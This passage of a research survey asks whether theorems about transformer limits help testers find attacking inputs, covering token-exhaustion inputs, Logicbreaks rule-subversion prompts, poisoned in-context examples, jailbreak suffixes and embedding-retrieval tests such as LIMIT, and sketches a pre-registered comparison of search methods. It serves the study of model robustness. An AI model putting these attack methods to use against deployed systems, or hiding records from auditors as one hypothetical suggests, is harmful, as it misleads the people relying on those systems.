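Operators can cap reasoning tokens, but then the attacker can aim for a wrong or missing answer instead. If the steps a task needs grow in proportion to input length, a long enough input will need more steps than any fixed cap allows. An attacker who can submit inputs of several sizes could find where accuracy starts to fall and then use inputs just above that size.

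Testers can look for this weakness by recording accuracy and reasoning tokens as the input grows. As a control, they can ask an easier question about inputs of the same length, such as finding the largest number in a list. GPT-5.2 used far fewer tokens on such questions, and on finding the largest number its token use did not rise with the length of the list. If token use rises only for the harder question, the cause is the reasoning required, not the length of the prompt. Tomlinson and colleagues did not search for the inputs that make the model use the most tokens, so an attacker who did might find considerably worse ones.

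## Have the limits revealed attackable inputs before testers did?

Researchers can credit a theorem with finding a weakness only if they had the theorem before they saw the failure, and often the failure came first. Barbero and colleagues developed their theory of representational collapse to explain mistakes Gemini had made in copying and counting. In 2025, researchers reported that the accuracy of embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts so that software can compare them, dropped sharply when the vectors had too few dimensions. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) then proved a limit that helps to explain the drop. For some sets of questions like "is A closer to B or to C?", every question can be answered correctly using vectors with enough dimensions, but using vectors with less than a certain fraction of those dimensions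 is no better than guessing. Similarly, researchers had found a jailbreak attack by automated search two years before Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, helped to explain it by measuring how it shifts a model's attention.

Many other theorems have not been tested on a real model. Chen and colleagues' result on chained lookups applies only to prompts longer than anyone could write. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) proves what a single layer of attention can represent exactly, and describes the benefits for safety as "prospective".

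In a few cases, the theory came first. Pasten and colleagues proved their continuity theorem before they tried pairs of Python functions, and Stambler and colleagues designed their algorithm before they looked for overwhelming strings. Other researchers have derived attacks or test sets from a simplified model and then tried them on larger models.

### A sum in place of an "or"

*Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2025) studies how to make a model break rules that its own prompt contains. Following the rules correctly means applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the results to the known facts, and repeating. The paper's running example is the video game Minecraft. If a player has a sheep and a log, the first round adds wool from the sheep and a stick from the log, the second adds string made from the wool, and the third adds a fishing rod made from the string and the stick.

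Xue and colleagues proved that a model can depart from the procedure only by forgetting a fact, skipping a rule that applies, or adding a fact that nothing supports.

They then constructed a transformer with one layer and one attention head that carries out one round of the procedure. To compute whether the player can have string, it adds up the contributions of all the rules that produce string and rounds the total to 0 or 1. This should be a logical "or", so that once one rule produces string, no further statement can take it away. But in a sum, a negative contribution can cancel a positive one. For each of the three errors, the researchers derived an addition to the prompt that exploits this.

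The table compares these derived attacks with attacks found by optimisation. The "small models" are transformers trained on the task using vectors of zeros and ones instead of text. The last column is for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Minecraft recipes written in English.

| Error | Derived attack, small models | Optimised attack, small models | Optimised attack, GPT-2 on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting a fact | worked | 99–100% | 14–21% |
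| Skipping a rule | worked | 100% | 11–29% |
| Adding unsupported facts | failed | 57–77% | 100% |

Two of the three derived attacks therefore worked on trained models as well as the hand-built one, once the researchers repeated the added material several times. The optimised search also succeeded at the third, so the small models did have that weakness, but the theory had not produced an input that exploited it.

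The derived attacks cannot be used on text directly, because they need vectors with negative entries, whereas an attacker typing a prompt can only choose among existing tokens. Xue and colleagues therefore attacked GPT-2 with an existing search algorithm and checked whether the results resembled the theory, which they did in some ways. When the attack made the model skip a rule, attention to that rule fell, for example from 0.95 to 0.30 in the sixth layer on the shortest problems. More than half of the important words in the attacker's desired output also appeared in the text the search found. This overlap is weaker evidence, because a search that rewards a certain output may well pick words from it whatever happens inside the model.

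The order of difficulty in the theory did not carry over to GPT-2. Adding unsupported facts was the only attack that failed in the form derived from the theory, but it was the easiest to achieve on GPT-2. For Llama 3, the evidence is 15 handwritten prompts using a kind of attack that was already well known. Attention to the rule also fell in Llama 3. Xue and colleagues call the link between their theory and large models "only correlational".

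### One altered example among forty

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) started from a stronger result, a proof that an attacker can choose a simplified model's exact output. The prompt contains 40 examples, each with 20 input numbers and an answer produced by the same hidden linear rule. The model has to apply that rule to a new set of inputs.

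The simplified model has one layer and no softmax. Earlier work had shown that training leads it to a simple method, in which the prediction is a weighted average of the answers in the prompt:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i\, y_i$$

Here *M* is the number of examples, $y_i$ is the answer in example *i*, and $s_i$ measures how well that example's inputs match the new ones. Suppose *M* is 40, the 39 unaltered examples contribute 2 to the prediction, and the attacker wants the model to output 10. The altered example must then contribute 8. If its $s_i$ is 4, its answer has to be 80, since 4 × 80/40 = 8. Ordinary answers in this task mostly lie between −9 and 9, so 80 is an obvious outlier, but the method has no step that would discard it. The attacker can also change the example's inputs instead of its answer.

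On one-layer models of this kind trained in the usual way, the calculated attack moved predictions almost exactly to the attacker's chosen number. On GPT-2-style transformers trained for the same task, it made predictions much worse but did not move them to the chosen number, so the proof predicted an untargeted attack on these models but not a targeted one. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the GPT-2-style models do not use the simple method, although some earlier papers had suggested that they do.

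The larger models were still vulnerable to targeted attacks, which the researchers found by following the gradient of the model's error. Changing the inputs of a single example was enough to steer an eight-layer model's output close to the target. Attacks that changed only the answers usually had to alter several examples.

An attacker could develop such an attack on a private copy and try it on another model. This worked between models with three or six layers but worked poorly between deeper ones, even when they differed only in their random starting weights. Inputs derived from a limit theorem may also transfer poorly, since they can depend on the weights, as in Hahn's proof for hard attention.

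Longer prompts could make the models more robust when the number of altered examples was fixed, but robustness stayed about the same when the proportion was fixed. This is the pattern the continuity theorem would suggest, since it concerns the share of changed tokens rather than their number, though the researchers trained a separate model for each prompt length.

Training removed much of the weakness, which would not have happened if the weakness came from a limit on expressivity. Models trained on prompts with three altered examples became considerably more robust, even to prompts with seven, and fine-tuning an existing model worked about as well as training a new one.

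### Can a search engine return every pair?

The best-known test set derived from a limit theorem tests document search. In a common design, a model, usually a transformer, turns each document into a single vector in advance. It then turns each query into a vector, and the software returns the documents whose vectors match it best. The limit comes from the geometry of these vectors, not from attention.

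Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions the vectors need if every possible set of *k* documents is to come out on top for some query. Let there be *n* documents, give all vectors length one, and require each document in the set to outscore all the others by at least 2γ. The number of dimensions *d* must then satisfy

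$$d \;\ge\; \frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of possible sets. The reason is that queries for two different sets have to point in clearly different directions, and *d* dimensions have room for only a limited number of these. With γ = 0.1, the ability to return any 100 of a million documents takes at least 425 dimensions, and any 1,000 of them takes 3,296. The embedding models in the study had between 1,024 and 4,096.

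Ordinary test sets would rarely reveal this kind of limit. Weller and colleagues give the example of QUEST, which has 3,357 queries, each with 20 correct answers among 325,000 documents. There are about $10^{91}$ possible sets of 20 documents.

They therefore built LIMIT, a test set that packs many combinations into a few documents. It has 50,000 short profiles of people, each listing just under 50 things the person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes quokkas?". Every query has exactly two right answers. These all come from the same 46 profiles, so nearly every possible pair of the 46 is the answer to some query.

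Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right profiles in their top 100 results. BM25, a much older keyword-matching method, came close to a perfect score. In a smaller version with only the 46 profiles, Gemini 2.5 Pro received all the profiles and 1,000 queries in one prompt and answered every query correctly. The queries are therefore easy for a system that can compare the texts directly.

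#### The failure was real, but the bound does not explain it

With LIMIT's numbers, the formula gives a minimum of 3 dimensions for vectors that can return every pair among 46 profiles, and 9 for every pair among 50,000. The models' vectors had over a thousand. Weller and colleagues also solved the 46-profile version with 12-dimensional vectors, which they adjusted directly instead of having a model produce them.

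S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that, by an older theorem, 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough if the right documents only have to score higher than the others by any margin. For LIMIT, that is 5 dimensions. Wang, Yin and colleagues proved in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* that when no minimum margin is required, the number of dimensions needed grows with *k* but not with the number of documents.

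Researchers disagree about whether the models fail because the data is unfamiliar. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned a model on similar profiles with different likes, but the share of right profiles in its top ten results only rose from near zero to 2.8%. They concluded that unfamiliar data was not the problem. S and colleagues raised the same measure from about 1% to about 40%, and they blame unfamiliar data, since few real documents are long lists of unrelated things. Their fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on an ordinary search benchmark by more than 40%.

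Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, separated the two possible causes by keeping the document vectors fixed and calculating, for each query, a vector that would retrieve the right documents. On nearly all of their 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these vectors found at least 95% of the right documents. The vectors that trained models produced for the same queries rarely found more than half, so training did not find the solutions that the document vectors allowed. On LIMIT, one fine-tuned model answered all of its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right profiles for new queries.

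Wikum and colleagues also proved that this can happen for a reason already seen with PARITY. In their constructed task, the right documents depend on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain words. A small network can compute this, but any learner that uses its training data only through averages, as standard training roughly does, needs exponentially many steps to do better than chance. Nobody has shown that real search queries contain hidden parities of this kind.

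#### Later test sets

The next theory-based test set is more closely connected to its theorem. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual single-vector design with one that keeps a separate vector for each token. It considers queries that combine several conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways, such as "red or blue, and cotton or linen". The number of dimensions a single vector needs can grow exponentially with the number of conditions, while the multi-vector design needs only polynomial size.

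Their test set, ANDOR, turns this into a search through 50,000 products in an online shop, many of which narrowly fail to meet the conditions. Multi-vector models did 2 to 10 times as well as single-vector models before fine-tuning and about twice as well after it. The gap remained even in a model that learned to produce both kinds of output in the same training run, so differences in training are a less likely explanation here than for LIMIT.

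The theorem still does not prove that single-vector models must fail on ANDOR. The smallest case it covers has two conditions with 16 options each and about 772 million yes-or-no attributes per document, while ANDOR has 400. The theorem predicted which design would do better, but the experiment was needed to measure the size of the gap.

A system can also pass a theory-based test and fail a slight variation of it. Bracher (2026), in *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity*, tested search systems in which a language model predicts relevant documents directly instead of comparing vectors. Two of them found 92% and 99% of the right profiles on LIMIT, counting only the top two results. Bracher then added some simple near-misses to the collection, a standard testing technique that requires no theorem about dimensions. The score of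 these systems fell to 51%, and that of keyword search fell from 86% to 21%.

None of these studies involved an attacker. A company that wanted to keep a contract out of an auditor's search results might bury the relevant term in a long list of unrelated ones, like the lists in LIMIT's profiles. It is unknown whether this would work on a real search engine, and an engine that also matched keywords would probably still find the contract. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove in advance which types of combination a model will fail on. Their theorem suggested what kind of test to build, but they had to run the test to find the failures.

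### Theory against plain search

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of theorem-guided search with random or optimised search on the same model. *Logicbreaks* (Xue et al.) comes close, because its theory-derived and optimised attacks had the same goals, but it does not compare how much work each approach took.

*Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (2025) compares search methods, though none of them uses a theorem. The target was a two-layer transformer that classifies images. A program called a solver worked out which pixel values would change the network's answer. It succeeded in 56 of 100 cases when it tried pixels in its default order. Starting with the pixels that most influenced the answer raised this to 60 and took much less time. Giving random values to an influential pixel worked in only 1% to 5% of cases, so most of the success in this experiment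 came from the solver rather than the choice of pixels.

The case for theory is that it narrows the search. No tester can try $10^{91}$ sets of documents, and without the dimension bound, testers had little reason to put nearly every pair from the same 46 profiles into one test. Theory also offers an alternative to waiting for failures. Mondal and Jagtap write in *In Transformer We Trust* (2026) that without a principled understanding of why transformers fail, attempts to fix them remain "ad hoc and reactive".

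The evidence above favours the opposing view, that real attacks mostly exploit what a model learned in training and have little to do with limits on computation. Training on altered examples made the regression models robust, and the document vectors in LIMIT allowed nearly perfect search. Testers can also predict failures from training itself. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that a system trained to predict text should do badly where the text is improbable, and it selects its tests of language models on that basis. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) uses small classifiers to predict which entities a search model will miss, without any theorem about what the model can represent.

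The two views are partly compatible, because a theorem can suggest a family of inputs that turns out to be hard for another reason, as happened with LIMIT.

### A test with the prediction written first

A fair test of theory-guided search could use a model that checks long files for a single wrong token. For example, a company might receive files of delivery records such as "ordered 40, delivered 40" and use a model to check whether every delivery matches its order. The company pays if the model's answer is yes.

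Each file in the input family has *n* records. The tester makes a clean copy, where everything matches, and an altered copy, where one delivered quantity is wrong. Both copies have the same number of tokens and the same ending, as the continuity theorem requires. The wrong record appears equally often near the start, in the middle and near the end. The program that writes the files also computes the right answers. The model must answer immediately, without reasoning or tools.

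**The controls.** Each control rules out a different explanation for a missed error:

- If one record in every 25 is wrong and the model still approves the file, it probably cannot do the task at all.
- If the tester asks about the wrong record by its number and the model gets it right, the model can read that record and compare the quantities.
- If a word that occurs nowhere else replaces the wrong quantity, attention should find it more easily, so the model should succeed at greater lengths.
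- The clean copies reveal a model that simply objects to every file.

The tester doubles *n* repeatedly from 25 to 3,200, which gives eight lengths, and uses 200 pairs of files at each. If the true accuracy is 90%, chance will typically move the measured accuracy by about two percentage points.

**The prediction.** The theorems contain unknown constants, so the tester has to measure something first. Let *G* be the lead of "yes" over "no" on clean files, and let *D*(*n*) be the amount by which one wrong record reduces that lead. The model catches the error as long as *D*(*n*) is larger than *G*. If dilution makes *D*(*n*) shrink like *a*/*n*, the model should begin to miss errors at

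$$n^{*} = \frac{a}{G}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *G* is 3 points at the three shortest lengths, and that a wrong record reduces the lead by 24 points at 25 records, 12 at 50 and 6 at 100. Then *a* is 600 and the predicted length is 200 records. Before trying longer files, the tester writes down that the model will catch at least 90% of the errors at 100 records and fewer than half at 400, that it will approve the files it gets wrong, and that it will stay above 90% on the first two controls at every length.

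The theorems put an upper limit on the influence of one token, but they do not prove this prediction, because the real influence could fall faster than the limit or, at these lengths, not fall at all. If *D*(*n*) stays the same from 25 to 100 records, the tester should record that the theory gives no reason to expect failure at the tested lengths.

The prediction also has to do better than the simpler one that accuracy will fall as the files get longer, which needs no theory and is often true. On pretrained models, a rule that expects failure everywhere did better than all seven theories that Altabaa and colleagues compared. The control with many wrong records does not show which prediction is right, because a model that overlooks each error with some fixed probability would also do better when there are more errors to find. Two better tests are whether *D*(*n*) keeps halving as the file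 doubles in length and whether the failures begin near the predicted length.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made 100 problems harder in graded steps, checked that each altered version was still valid, and defined each model's collapse point, where failure begins, relative to its own score on the original problems. In tests of four models, the collapse point depended on the kind of alteration, so a length that causes a model to fail on delivery records may be harmless in another kind of file.

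**The rival searches.** The tester then gives three methods the same number of model calls, say 5,000 each. The theory-guided method has to pay for its measurements at short lengths out of this budget, and spends the rest on files longer than $n^{*}$. The random method chooses the length of the file and the position and size of the error by chance. The optimised method starts with a random altered file, makes small changes to the matching records, and keeps those that bring the model closer to a wrong answer. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a standard measure for such a search, the margin loss:

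$$\max\!\left(f_y - \max_{k \neq y} f_k + \kappa,\; 0\right)$$

Here $f_y$ is the score of the right answer, the inner maximum is the highest score among the wrong answers, and κ is a margin the tester chooses. The loss reaches zero once a wrong answer outscores the right one by κ.

For each method, the tester records how many calls it took to find the first failure, how many failures it found, and how many of those also occur in a second model. Methods based on theory could do better on the last count, because Anwar and colleagues found that optimised attacks transferred poorly between large models, and a rule such as "one error in a file of 400 records" does not refer to any model's weights.

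This comparison gives all three methods the delivery records from the start, but the theory may be most useful for choosing that kind of file. The tester should therefore run a second round with, for example, 20 kinds of task. The theory-guided method ranks them in advance and starts with those predicted to be hardest, while the other two find the tasks where the model is weak by trial. If random choice finds a failure just as quickly, the theory has saved the tester no work, even if its prediction about the delivery records was correct.
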